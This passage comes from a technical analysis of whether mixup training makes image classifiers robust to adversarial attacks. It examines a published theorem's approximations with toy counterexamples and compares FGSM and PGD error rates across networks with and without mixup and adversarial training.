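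This more accurate approximation has a more complicated formula, whose terms do not correspond to those of the adversarial loss. Its main penalty pulls the network's gradient towards the gradient of a good linear model of the data, whereas a penalty aimed only at robustness to small perturbations would pull it towards zero. This fits the original argument for mixup, which was that it encourages linear behaviour between training points. Like $\mathcal{R}_2$, the penalty shrinks as predictions become confident, but Carratino and colleagues argue that the softened labels keep predictions from becoming confident enough for the penalty to disappear.

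Their description also implies that a network trained with mixup has learned from shrunken images and should be given them at test time. Shrinking the test images and stretching the output back afterwards mostly improved accuracy on clean images. With $\alpha = 0.5$ on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 77.66% to 77.80%, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, it fell from 47.61% to 47.19%. The correction changes nothing for centred data and networks of the kind in Theorem 3.3, because shrinking the input shrinks the output by the same factor, and stretching the output cancels this.

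Carratino and colleagues also proved that, for linear regression with squared error, the model that minimizes the mixup loss is the ordinary least-squares model. Lemma 3.1 gives the same result. For centred data and a linear model without a constant term, $\mathcal{R}_1$ and $\mathcal{R}_2$ add up to $-\bar{u}$ times the standard loss, plus a constant. The approximate mixup loss is therefore $1-\bar{u}$ times the standard loss, plus the same constant, and both losses have their minimum at the same weights. So mixup does not necessarily train a different model just because its loss contains gradient penalties.

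## What the bound guarantees and what it leaves open

The radius in the theorem depends on the trained classifier, and it is always a fraction of a margin that the classifier already has. This follows from the definitions. In the tighter version of the theorem, the radius for the $i$-th example is $\bar{u}\,c\sqrt{d}\,R_i$, and $c\sqrt{d}$ is at most the length of $x_i$. For a linear classifier or a ReLU network without bias terms, $\nabla f(x_i)\cdot x_i = f(x_i)$, so

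$$\bar{u}\,c\sqrt{d}\,R_i \;\le\; \bar{u}\,\|x_i\|_2\,\frac{|\nabla f(x_i)\cdot x_i|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2\,\|x_i\|_2} \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}\cdot\frac{|f(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_2}$$

The last fraction is the linearised margin, which is how far the image would have to move for the score to reach zero if the gradient stayed the same. For a linear classifier it is the exact distance to the boundary.

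At $\alpha = 1$ the radius is at most a third of the linearised margin. The theorem sets no minimum margin, so a classifier whose boundary almost touches every training image also satisfies it, but with a tiny radius.

No perturbation within this radius can change a linear classifier's decision on a training example, whether or not the classifier was trained with mixup. The inequality limits the loss, and it also holds for any weights that classify the training set correctly, including weights found by ERM. An attack that covers a fraction $\bar{u}$ of the margin lowers the size of the score from $s$ to $(1-\bar{u})s$, so the adversarial loss at this radius depends only on the scores. Multiplying all the weights by ten can make that loss almost zero without moving the boundary.

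The limit on the loss is also weak, because the exact mixup loss cannot approach zero. The loss on a blend with label $(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ is at least the entropy of that label, which averages 0.5 at $\alpha = 1$. With two balanced classes, half of the blends combine different labels, so the mixup loss is at least 0.25. The loss on a misclassified example is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Even if the exact mixup loss bounded the exact adversarial loss of a deep network, the bound alone would allow an attack to succeed on up to 36% of the training examples at a mixup loss of 0.25.

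### Directions in which the training data do not vary

The two-point example shows how narrow the margin can become while the mixup loss stays the same. The training examples are $(2, 1)$ with label 1 and $(-2, -1)$ with label 0, and every blend lies on the line between them. The vector $(-1, 2)$ is perpendicular to that line. Take the weights

$$\theta = 0.4\times(2, 1) + b\times(-1, 2)$$

Changing $b$ doesn't change any score on the line, so the mixup loss and the ERM loss both stay the same. But it lengthens $\theta$ and tilts the boundary towards the two points.

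| $b$ | Weights | Exact mixup loss, α = 1 | Distance to boundary | Radius in the theorem | Exact adversarial loss at that radius | Exact adversarial loss at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.320 | 2.24 | 0.745 | 0.234 | 0.192 |
| 1 | (−0.2, 2.4) | 0.320 | 0.83 | 0.277 | 0.234 | 0.372 |
| 4 | (−3.2, 8.4) | 0.320 | 0.22 | 0.074 | 0.234 | 2.574 |

The bound holds in every row because the radius shrinks with the margin. At a fixed radius of 0.5, the attacker fails against the first two classifiers but flips the third classifier's predictions on both examples.

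Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, state more generally that the part of $\theta$ perpendicular to all the training data has no effect on the mixup loss of a linear model. The mixup loss therefore permits a large $b$ in this example, but training will not necessarily produce one. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a blend to the weights, so $b$ keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it.

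CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, so the images probably vary at least slightly in every direction. However, $\mathcal{R}_2$ penalises a steep slope only lightly in directions where the images hardly differ. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so such slopes are likely to occur along fine pixel-level patterns, which an attacker limited only by a norm can use.

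Independent noise, by contrast, penalises all directions equally. To second order, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel increases an example's loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 g(1-g)\|\theta\|_2^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the increase is 0.0004 at $b = 0$ and 0.042 at $b = 4$, so the loss now favours the wider margin. *Noisy Feature Mixup* (2021) combines mixing with noise, and its version of the proof has a separate term for the noise.

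Results on image corruptions are consistent with this account. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) combined mixup with distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher, and tested the students on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The students gained most on smooth corruptions and less on high-frequency ones. However, corruptions are not adversarial attacks, and distillation may explain part of the pattern.

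Chidambaram and colleagues proved a margin result that does not start from the classifier's existing margin, for an idealised classifier that minimises the mixup loss over a very flexible class of functions. Suppose a point lies on line segments between training examples, and every such segment has one end in class A, with the point nearer to that end. The idealised classifier then assigns the point to A, given a mild condition on the mixing distribution that Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) meets. The distance from such a point to the nearest training example in A can be up to half the distance between the classes.

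This guarantee covers only points on the segments. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 define about 1.25 billion segments, but these have no volume in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and the mixup loss does not constrain the idealised classifier anywhere else. In two dimensions, the segments pass close to most points between the classes. On a version of two moons with a wider gap between the crescents, Chidambaram and colleagues found that an ordinary two-layer network separated the classes almost entirely by their horizontal position, while networks trained with mixup followed the curves.

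For some data, mixup does not change the decision boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues considered linear classifiers on $n$ random Gaussian points in more than $10n\ln n + n - 1$ dimensions, which is about 4,700 dimensions for 100 points. With probability at least $1 - 2/n$, the best mixup weights within the data's span have the same direction as the weights ERM reaches by gradient descent. Both give the linear classifier with the widest possible margin, so mixup does not improve on ERM here, even though the mixup bound holds.

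### The conditions of the theorem

The theorem covers only two classes, but part of the proof extends to more. With several classes, an example's contribution to $\mathcal{R}_1$ is proportional to the score of the correct class minus the average score weighted by the predicted probabilities. This difference cannot be negative when the correct class has the highest score. The quadratic term is harder to handle. With two classes, the same direction raises the linear and quadratic terms fastest, but with more classes the two directions may differ.

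The theorem also requires the classifier to get every training example right, and mixup can prevent this. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network on the points 0, 1 and 2, with the outer points in one class and the middle point in the other. Blends of the outer points land on or near the middle point with the wrong label. At $\alpha = 1$ the network gave the middle point a 0.156 probability of belonging to the outer class, but at $\alpha = 32$ this rose to 0.603, so the network misclassified it. Mixup interfered less with training on ordinary image datasets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, training accuracy on unmixed images was within 1% of ERM's even at $\alpha = 1024$, where almost every blend is an equal average.

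A few misclassified examples also weaken the bound only slightly. Each one contributes to $\mathcal{R}_1$ with the wrong sign, so the approximate mixup loss falls short by at most $2\bar{u}\,|g_i - y_i|\,|f(x_i)|/n$. If 1% of the examples are misclassified, each with $|f(x_i)| = 2$, the total shortfall at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.012.

The problem may be larger early in training. In *MixupE*, which shares an author with the theorem, Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022) found that the first-order penalty can have a negative coefficient during the initial phase of training on CIFAR-10, in which case mixup favours larger gradients. They plotted the minimum over all images and classes, so a single negative case could produce this result, and the average penalty may still have been positive. Their remedy adds the absolute value of an estimated first-order term to the mixup loss. It raised ImageNet accuracy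 by 0.8 percentage points over mixup, but it was designed to improve generalisation, not resistance to attacks.

In the linear case, centred data and the absence of bias terms together make the score zero at the average image. If the data are centred but the classifier adds a constant $k$ to its score, moving an image a fraction $\bar{u}$ of the way to the average changes its score from $f(x_i)$ to $(1-\bar{u})f(x_i) + \bar{u}k$. With $k = 1$, the score of a class 1 image that starts at 2 falls half as much as it would without the constant, so the image's guaranteed radius halves. An image of class 0 with a score of −2 gets a radius one and a half times as large. If $k$ is greater than $f(x_i)$, the move raises the score of a class 1 image, and the argument gives it no guaranteed radius. Most practical networks contain such constants, as explicit biases or as the learned shifts in batch normalisation,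 a standard layer that rescales a network's internal signals.

The adversarial loss in the theorem is an average over training images. Zhang, Deng and colleagues separately bounded the ordinary loss on new images for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, and for two-layer networks that mix hidden features. The paper does not bound the adversarial loss on new images, which is what an attack on a test set measures.

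### How far the approximations can be trusted

In their two-moons experiment, Zhang, Deng and colleagues found that the quadratic approximation was accurate for both the mixup loss and the adversarial loss with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. But no straight line separates the two crescents in their standard form, so the logistic regression could not have met the condition of zero training errors. Such errors keep the model's scores moderate.

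The approximation does much worse when a classifier is both correct and confident. In the two-point example with $b = 0$, scaling the weights changes the size of the score but doesn't move the boundary.

| Size of score | Approximate mixup loss | Exact mixup loss | Exact adversarial loss at the theorem's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.320 | 0.234 |
| 3.55 | 0.118 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.00095 | 0.458 | 0.0013 |

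As the score grows, the approximate mixup loss goes to zero while the exact mixup loss rises without limit, because a very confident classifier does badly on blends of the two classes. At a score of 10, the approximate mixup loss is smaller than the exact adversarial loss, so it is no longer an upper bound on that loss. Real mixup training would not reach that score in this example, since the exact mixup loss is lowest at a score of about 3.55. Even at 3.55, though, the approximate loss is less than half the exact loss.

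Lamb and colleagues, who extended the bound to adversarial training, give the approximation error as order $(1-\lambda)^3$. Under the distribution used in the proof, $(1-\lambda)^3$ averages 0.1 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with 0.167 for $(1-\lambda)^2$. The cubic factor also multiplies the effect of a displacement as large as the distance between two photographs, so the cubic term is not obviously negligible.

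Zou and colleagues showed that mixup implicitly regularises derivatives of every order along the directions between training points, and that a Taylor expansion may need very many terms to keep the remainder small. For a ReLU network, extra terms in the expansion of the score do not help because they are all zero. An expansion around $x_i$ does not describe the score outside the linear region containing $x_i$.

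A network with two inputs and no biases shows the consequence:

$$f(x) = x_1 - 10\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.1x_1)$$

Let the training examples be $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and $(-1, 0)$ with label 0. Their scores are 1 and −2, so both are classified correctly, and the data are centred. At $(1, 0)$ the second unit is inactive, the gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the linearised margin is 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the theorem gives this point a radius of 1/3. But the second unit becomes active when $x_2$ rises above $0.1x_1$, and the score then drops steeply. The true distance to the boundary is 0.196, which is less than the radius, and the worst perturbation of length 1/3 lowers the score to −1.40.

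Averaged over the two points, each with its own radius, the approximate mixup loss (0.356) is larger than the approximate adversarial loss (0.322), as the theorem requires. However, the exact mixup loss (0.380) is smaller than the exact adversarial loss (0.927). Convexity guarantees the inequality between the exact losses for logistic regression, but that inequality can fail for a ReLU network that meets every condition of Theorem 3.3.

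### How small the radius can be

Zhang, Deng and colleagues tracked $R$, the smallest cosine in the theorem, in a toy experiment with 100 Gaussian points in ten dimensions, labelled by a random linear rule. In a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 50 units, $R$ rose from 0.0000227 at the start of training to 0.0611 at the end. Many of the cosines were much larger, and several exceeded 0.8.

If the gradients pointed in random directions, the smallest cosine across 100 such points would be about 0.004, so training did align the gradients with the data. At $\alpha = 1$, however, a smallest cosine of 0.0611 gives a radius of only 2% of the length of the shortest example. The per-example version of the bound gives a much larger radius for points with large cosines.

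Zhang, Deng and colleagues expected $R$ to rise because, once the model classifies every training example correctly, larger scores reduce the logistic loss further. A larger cosine increases a score, but multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant greater than one can also do so, by enlarging the gradient while leaving the cosine unchanged. The argument therefore makes a rise in $R$ plausible but not certain. It also applies to logistic loss in general, so it is no reason to expect larger cosines from mixup than from ERM.

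Because $R$ is a minimum, it can only fall as more examples are added for a given set of weights. Theorem 3.2 replaces it, for logistic regression, with a constant $\tilde{R}$ that does not depend on the number of examples. The main extra assumption is that the weights minimising the approximate mixup loss fall, with high probability, in a set $\Theta^*$ such that a share $p$ of the data has a cosine of at least $\tau$ with every member of the set. The images must also have limited length. Then

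$$\tilde{R} = \tau\,\min\left\{\frac{p\,\kappa_1}{2\kappa_2 - p(\kappa_2-\kappa_1)},\; \sqrt{\frac{4\kappa p}{2 - p + 4\kappa p}}\right\}$$

where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are lower and upper limits on the prediction error $|g_i - y_i|$, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on $g_i(1-g_i)$.

The constant is positive but can be very small. Suppose half of the data has a cosine of at least 0.1 and scores range in size from 0 to 6. Then $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa$ are about 0.0025, $\kappa_2$ is 0.5 and $\tilde{R}$ is about 0.00016. The assumption also already includes much of what one would want from mixup, because a cosine of at least $\tau$ means a margin of at least $\tau\|x\|_2$.

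If some weights classify all the training data correctly with a positive margin, scaling them up drives the approximate mixup loss towards zero, as in the two-point example, and no finite weights attain the minimum. The proof of Theorem 3.2 avoids this problem by assuming that $\Theta^*$ is bounded, but the mixup approximation does not itself limit the size of the weights. The appendix has a similar result for ReLU networks that also assumes a minimum gradient length for part of the data.

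### Later uses of the bound

Later papers sometimes drop the theorem's qualifications. *Elliptic Loss Regularization* (Hasan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theorem as showing that the loss at interpolated points is an upper bound on the $\ell_2$ adversarial training loss. This summary omits the two approximations, and the small ReLU network above is a counterexample to the unqualified claim at the theorem's radii.

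Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, compare mixup with methods that guard against a worst case. They place mixup among the methods that change the training distribution and then minimise the ordinary average loss over it. Mixup does not perform the maximisation used in adversarial training, so any protection against the worst case has to come indirectly.

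In linear least squares, mixup alone leaves the solution unchanged. Hanselle and colleagues also showed that mixing first and then adding Gaussian noise gives the same solution there as adding only noise with a larger variance, by a factor of 1.5 at $\alpha = 1$. They constructed a logistic regression problem in which mixup does change the solution, so the equivalence with ERM depends on the model and the loss. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds protection against shifts in the data distribution, but its convergence result describes how quickly the estimator improves with more data and does not tighten the adversarial bound.

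Zhang, Deng and colleagues limited their claim to small, mostly single-step attacks and left multi-step attacks to future work. But an attack's radius doesn't depend on its number of steps. Evaluators often run single-step FGSM and multi-step PGD at the same radius, and a bound on the exact adversarial loss would cover both.

The approximation helps explain the restriction to single steps. For a ReLU network, the approximate adversarial loss uses only the score and its gradient at the original image, and FGSM also uses the gradient there. In the two-input network, a single step of length 1/3 from $(1, 0)$ follows the gradient along the first coordinate and leaves the score at 0.67, so the classification is still correct. PGD with random restarts can start where the other unit is active, and following the gradient from there crosses the boundary.

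## Attacks on networks trained with mixup alone

Mixup greatly lowers a network's error under FGSM but barely changes it under attacks of ten or more steps. The first mixup paper already reported both results. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks (convolutional networks 101 layers deep) on ImageNet, two with ERM and one with mixup, and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. In the white-box tests, they attacked each network using its own gradients, with FGSM and with ten steps of I-FGSM. In the black-box tests, they created adversarial images using one ERM network and tested the other ERM network and the mixup network on them.

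| Attack | Top-1 error, ERM | Top-1 error, mixup | Top-5 error, ERM | Top-5 error, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box I-FGSM | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
| Transferred I-FGSM | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the network's five highest scores.

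Zhang and colleagues describe the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust than the ERM network to white-box FGSM "in terms of Top-1 error", but the two errors differ by a factor of only 1.2. The figure of 2.7 matches the ratio of the accuracies, 24.8% to 9.3%. Accuracy ratios also match the paper's other two comparisons, a factor of 1.25 for transferred FGSM (54.0% to 43.0%) and a gain of about 40% for transferred I-FGSM (59.1% to 42.7%). Such a ratio means little when both accuracies are close to zero. Under white-box I-FGSM, the mixup network's accuracy is 0.4% and the ERM network's is 0.1%, which would make the mixup network four times as robust. Zhang and colleagues don't claim this. They say that neither network is robust to that attack, and the mixup network has a slightly higher top-5 error.

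The gain under FGSM is too large to come from better accuracy on clean images. Elsewhere in the paper, after 200 epochs, ResNet-101 has a clean top-1 error of 22.0% with ERM and 20.8% with mixup. Mixup therefore reduces error by 1.2 percentage points on clean images, compared with 15.5 under FGSM.

The transfer results are harder to interpret because the adversarial images were built on an ERM network. Perturbations that fool one ERM network may work better against another ERM network than against a network trained differently, so the mixup network's lower error could partly reflect how much it differs from the source network. Building the images on a second mixup network would show how much of the reduction comes from this difference, but the experiment had only one mixup network. An attacker who knew about the mixup training would also build the images on a mixup network.

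### CIFAR-10 and house numbers

Lamb and colleagues ran the comparison on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN consists of close-up photographs of house numbers, sorted by digit. They used two residual networks, a WideResNet and the smaller PreActResNet18. FGSM and PGD both had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and PGD took steps of 2/255. All figures are error rates on test images.

| Dataset and network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
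|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ERM | 4.4% | 56.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| | Mixup | 3.3% | 32.6% | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | ERM | 5.9% | 78.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| | Mixup | 4.4% | 38.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | ERM | 3.1% | 39.4% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| | Mixup | 2.6% | 26.9% | 90.2% | 98.8% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | ERM | 3.5% | 50.7% | 96.4% | 98.6% |
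| | Mixup | 2.9% | 31.9% | 98.4% | 99.95% |

The WideResNet trained with mixup correctly classifies an average of about 6,740 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images after FGSM, 725 after seven steps of PGD and 73 after twenty. The number of correct classifications falls by about 90% between seven and twenty steps, so PGD had not reached its full effect at seven steps and may not have done so at twenty.

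On SVHN, mixup gives no advantage under the 20-step attack. The mixup WideResNet differs from ERM by less than the reported spread, and the mixup PreActResNet18 is 1.3 points worse than ERM, well outside the spread.

FGSM error also varies widely between undefended networks. The two ERM networks on CIFAR-10 differ by 21 points under FGSM, nearly as much as ERM and mixup differ on the WideResNet, yet 20-step PGD breaks both ERM networks completely. By FGSM error alone, the mixup WideResNet would even rank above an adversarially trained one, whose error rises only from 41.9% under FGSM to 54.9% under 20-step PGD.

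At these radii, a stronger evaluation such as AutoAttack could only lower the remaining accuracy, which is at most 0.7% for the mixup WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

### Other results with a single step

Zhang, Deng and colleagues opened their paper on the theorem with an FGSM experiment on SVHN. They trained one WideResNet with ERM and one with mixup, attacked 1,000 random test images, and found a clear advantage for mixup. They used weak mixing, with $\lambda$ drawn from the asymmetric distribution Beta(5, 0.5). The identity from their proof then gives a mean displacement $\bar{u}$ of 0.14, about the same as ordinary mixup at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the benefit under FGSM does not depend on heavy mixing. For other attacks on mixup, they cite Lamb and colleagues, who found that PGD removes the benefit.

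Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, report accuracy under FGSM instead of error, so higher numbers are better in their table:

| Dataset | ERM | Mixup | Manifold Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% |
| SVHN | 21.5% | 57.0% | 65.9% |

The table gives no perturbation radius, and its numbers don't agree well with those in the later paper by Lamb and colleagues, although the two papers share several authors. On SVHN, a WideResNet trained with ERM has an accuracy of 21.5% here. That is an error of 78.5%, about twice the 39.4% in the later paper. The ranking of the two kinds of mixup is also inconsistent. Manifold Mixup beats ordinary mixup here, but in the later paper it has a higher FGSM error on both WideResNets (38.4% against 32.6% on CIFAR-10) and a slightly lower one on both PreActResNet18 networks. I would not use FGSM results like these to choose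 between mixup variants.

Verma and colleagues also state that Manifold Mixup did not significantly improve robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD. They had not expected it to, because mixing covers only some of the directions around each example. However, they suggested that it might make an attacker search more directions and so use more computation. The later figures fit that suggestion. For PreActResNet18 on SVHN, accuracy after seven steps of PGD is 27.5% with Manifold Mixup and 3.6% with ERM, but Manifold Mixup's accuracy falls to 6.0% after twenty steps. The attacker needs thirteen more gradient computations per image, which is a trivial amount.

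### Why one step fails where twenty succeed

As Lamb and colleagues describe it, PGD starts from the clean image, so its first step uses the same gradient signs as FGSM but covers only a quarter of the distance. On CIFAR-10, the mixup WideResNet correctly classifies two thirds of the test images after FGSM, but fewer than one in a hundred after 20 steps of PGD. So for most images, an adversarial example exists within the radius, but the gradient at the clean image does not point toward it.

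The same is true of ERM, to a lesser degree: the ERM WideResNet correctly classifies 43% of the images under FGSM and none after 20 steps of PGD. PGD error is close to 100% for both networks, so the gap between FGSM and PGD error is wider for mixup only because its FGSM error is lower. Explaining the wider gap therefore means explaining why the first gradient is less useful to an attacker after mixup training.

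The smaller gradients that Zhang and colleagues measured cannot explain the gap by themselves, because PGD would also fail if the gradients stayed small throughout the permitted region.

The difficulty of an attack also depends on how steep the scores are relative to the correct class's lead, and mixup may shrink both. Choi, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation*, compared networks on CIFAR-100 and found that mixup made the predicted probabilities less confident on both training and test images. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 10, and changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ can reduce the lead by $400\epsilon$. The attacker needs $\epsilon = 0.025$, or about 6/255. Halving all the scores halves their gradients and softens the predictions, but the lead falls to 5 and the slope to 200, so the attacker still needs 0.025. A smaller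 gradient norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the size of the lead is also reported.

The robustness to FGSM is gradient masking in the sense defined earlier, but the masking only works against single-step attacks. Mixup networks mostly don't show the usual warning signs of masking that also defeats iterative attacks. PGD is stronger than FGSM in every row of the table, and on ImageNet the white-box attacks are much stronger than the transferred ones. White-box FGSM gives an error of 75.2%, compared with 46.0% for transferred FGSM, and the corresponding errors for I-FGSM are 99.6% and 40.9%.

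Verma and colleagues also ran an attack of 200 steps with no limit on the total perturbation. It reduced the accuracy of the mixup network to 1% and that of the Manifold Mixup network to 0%, which they took as evidence that gradient masking was not the main reason for their FGSM results. I think this conclusion goes too far. The attack shows that repeated gradient steps eventually find adversarial examples, but it doesn't test whether the first gradient misleads a one-step attack like the FGSM attack in their table.

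The PGD results rule out one simple form of masking, in which the gradient is exactly zero at the clean image. A search that starts there would never move, so the attack would fail no matter how many steps it took. For the mixup WideResNet, at most 0.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images can have a zero gradient at the start. Softer predictions also make a vanishing cross-entropy gradient less likely.

The loss may curve near the image, so that its gradient changes direction or grows a short distance away. PGD, unlike FGSM, can follow such changes. This would explain both parts of the result, but it is inferred from error rates, and none of these papers measured how the gradient changes within the radius.

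A gap between FGSM and PGD also does not prove that the network's scores are curved. With more than two classes it can arise even when every score is linear. Here is an invented example with three classes, two pixels and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2. The correct class A leads both B and C by 4. If the attacker changes the pixels by $(a, b)$, then

$$\text{B gains } 2a - b \text{ on A}, \qquad \text{C gains } -a + 1.5b \text{ on A}$$

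The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines these two gains, weighted by the predicted probabilities of B and C. The probabilities are equal at first, so the combined gain is proportional to $a + 0.5b$ and FGSM increases both pixels by 2. B gains 2, C gains 1, and A still leads by 2.

PGD with steps of 0.5 also begins by increasing both pixels. After two steps, B's score is 0.5 higher than C's, which gives B enough weight in the gradient to reverse the sign for the second pixel, so the attack starts lowering that pixel. After seven steps the perturbation is $(2, -1.5)$, B's score has risen by 5.5, and the classifier predicts B. FGSM failed because its single step combined the gradients for raising B and C, which require opposite changes to the second pixel.

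Mixup could make this more common. Scaling all the scores down softens the predictions and spreads the weight more evenly over the wrong classes, so the first gradient mixes their directions more evenly. Whether this matters much in real networks is an open question, but checking takes little compute.

**Constraint along only a few directions.** Verma and colleagues' point about directions explains why adversarial examples remain, but not why FGSM misses them. In the two-point example of the previous section, the classifier with $b = 4$ has weights $(-3.2, 8.4)$, and its steepest slope lies mostly in the direction that mixup does not constrain. The gradient gives this slope directly, so a single FGSM step of 0.2 per coordinate lowers the score of the point $(2, 1)$ from 2 to −0.32 and changes the prediction. If unconstrained directions fully explained these attack results, one step would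 work about as well as twenty.

The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. Mixup leaves steep slopes in directions that the blends hardly cover, and these slopes are harder to detect from the clean image than after ERM training. Competition between wrong classes may add to the effect. Smaller gradients at the image then partly explain why FGSM fails, but they are weak evidence of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

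### Tests that would separate the explanations

Several simple measurements would tell these explanations apart.

The first concerns gradient size. A test image's linearised margin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the correct class's lead in score over a rival, divided by the largest rate at which changing all the pixels can reduce that lead, using the rival that gives the smallest result. Rescaling the scores does not affect this margin, so if it is no larger after mixup than after ERM, the smaller gradients reflect only the scale of the scores. The measurements by Zhang and colleagues don't settle this, because they measured gradients at points between training images and did not report the lead.

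One test for curvature is to keep the direction of the FGSM step fixed and vary its length from 1/255 to 8/255. If errors rise and then fall, the full step overshoots adversarial examples that a shorter step would have found. A more direct test is to compare the gradient at the clean image with the gradient after the first PGD step. Low similarity would mean that the attack direction changes within the first quarter of the radius.

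The three-class effect calls for a different one-step attack. The attacker picks one wrong class and follows the gradient of its score minus the correct class's score, rather than the gradient of the overall loss. On CIFAR-10 this takes nine attempts per image, one for each wrong class. If the best of the nine does nearly as well as PGD, most of the gap comes from the way cross-entropy combines the classes, and curvature is a minor factor.

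One could test the account based on directions by confining PGD to part of the image space. Principal component analysis sorts directions by how much the training images vary along them. One attack would perturb images only along the directions with the most variation, and a second attack with the same radius would use only those with the least. If the account is right, mixup should help against the first attack and make little difference against the second.

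Lamb and colleagues ran more thorough tests, with attacks of up to 1,000 steps, radii from 1/255 to 50/255, and adversarial images transferred between networks. They used these tests only on adversarially trained networks, with and without mixing, because they wanted to check the combination of adversarial training and mixing for masking.

The tests at small radii would be the most useful to repeat on networks trained with mixup alone. A ten-step attack at 4/255 already reduces the ImageNet network's accuracy to almost zero, so any real protection must be at smaller radii. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation for a typical image were 0.5/255 after ERM and 1/255 after mixup. Mixup would have doubled the perturbation an attacker needs, which is the kind of benefit the theorem was meant to explain, but multi-step error at 4/255 or 8/255 would still be close to 100% for both networks.

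## Mixup combined with adversarial defences

Because mixup alone gives almost no protection against multi-step attacks, several groups have combined it with adversarial training. The clearest benefit is better accuracy on clean images. Gains in robust accuracy have been small, and smaller than those from CutMix or additional training images.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. Lamb and colleagues designed Interpolated Adversarial Training to reduce this cost. Each training step works as follows:

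1. Blend the clean images in a batch as in ordinary mixup, and compute the loss $L_c$ on the blends.
2. Attack the unblended images with seven steps of PGD.
3. Blend the attacked images with one another, together with their original labels, and compute the loss $L_a$.
4. Update the weights to lower the average of the two losses, $(L_c + L_a)/2$.

The mixing used $\alpha = 1$, and the attack had an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison also learned from both clean and attacked images, so the only difference is the mixing. Mixing adds very little computation, because the seven-step attack takes most of the time.

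The table gives error rates on test images, with the same attack settings as for the networks trained with mixup alone.

| Dataset and network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial | 12.3% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 54.9% |
| | Adversarial + mixup | 6.5% | 33.8% | 49.9% | 54.9% |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 14.1% | 48.6% | 57.8% | 61.0% |
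| | Adversarial + mixup | 10.1% | 40.7% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| SVHN, WideResNet | Adversarial | 6.1% | 29.1% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| | Adversarial + mixup | 3.5% | 22.1% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 5.3% | 26.8% | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| | Adversarial + mixup | 3.6% | 23.6% | 47.7% | 54.6% |

On CIFAR-10, mixing nearly halves the WideResNet's clean error, which means it classifies about 590 more of the 10,000 clean test images correctly. Its error under 20-step PGD is unchanged.

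Lamb and colleagues compare each method's clean error with that of ERM, which is 4.4%. Adversarial training raises it by 178%, and adversarial training with mixup raises it by 45%. But mixup also lowers the clean error of ordinary training to 3.3%, so a fairer comparison uses mixup on both sides. In that comparison, adversarial training still doubles the error. The increase is 3.2 percentage points with mixup and 7.9 without, so mixup does reduce the increase, but by less than it appears to when both versions are compared with ERM.

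The SVHN WideResNet's error under 20-step PGD is 4.9 points higher with mixup than without it, and the reported spread is only about half a point. Lamb and colleagues say their method improves robustness on this network, which is true of the version that uses Manifold Mixup (52.8%) but not of the version that uses mixup.

The advantage also shrinks under longer attacks on the other networks. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, mixing leads by 8.0 points under FGSM and 1.1 points after seven attack steps, but has no lead after twenty. The advantage shrinks even more sharply for networks trained with mixup alone.

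To test whether longer attacks would open a gap, Lamb and colleagues attacked PreActResNet18 networks for up to 1,000 steps at a radius of 5/255. After five steps, the network with mixing had the lower error (41.3% against 42.4%). After ten steps it had the higher error, and after 1,000 its error was 45.6% against 43.8%. Almost all of the increase in error came within the first 20 steps, so the extra robustness that both networks get from adversarial training doesn't depend on stopping the attack early.

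The effect also depends on the radius, as a test with 20 steps of PGD showed:

| Radius | Adversarial training | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| 2/255 | 28.5% | 25.6% |
| 5/255 | 43.7% | 45.0% |
| 10/255 | 74.7% | 78.5% |
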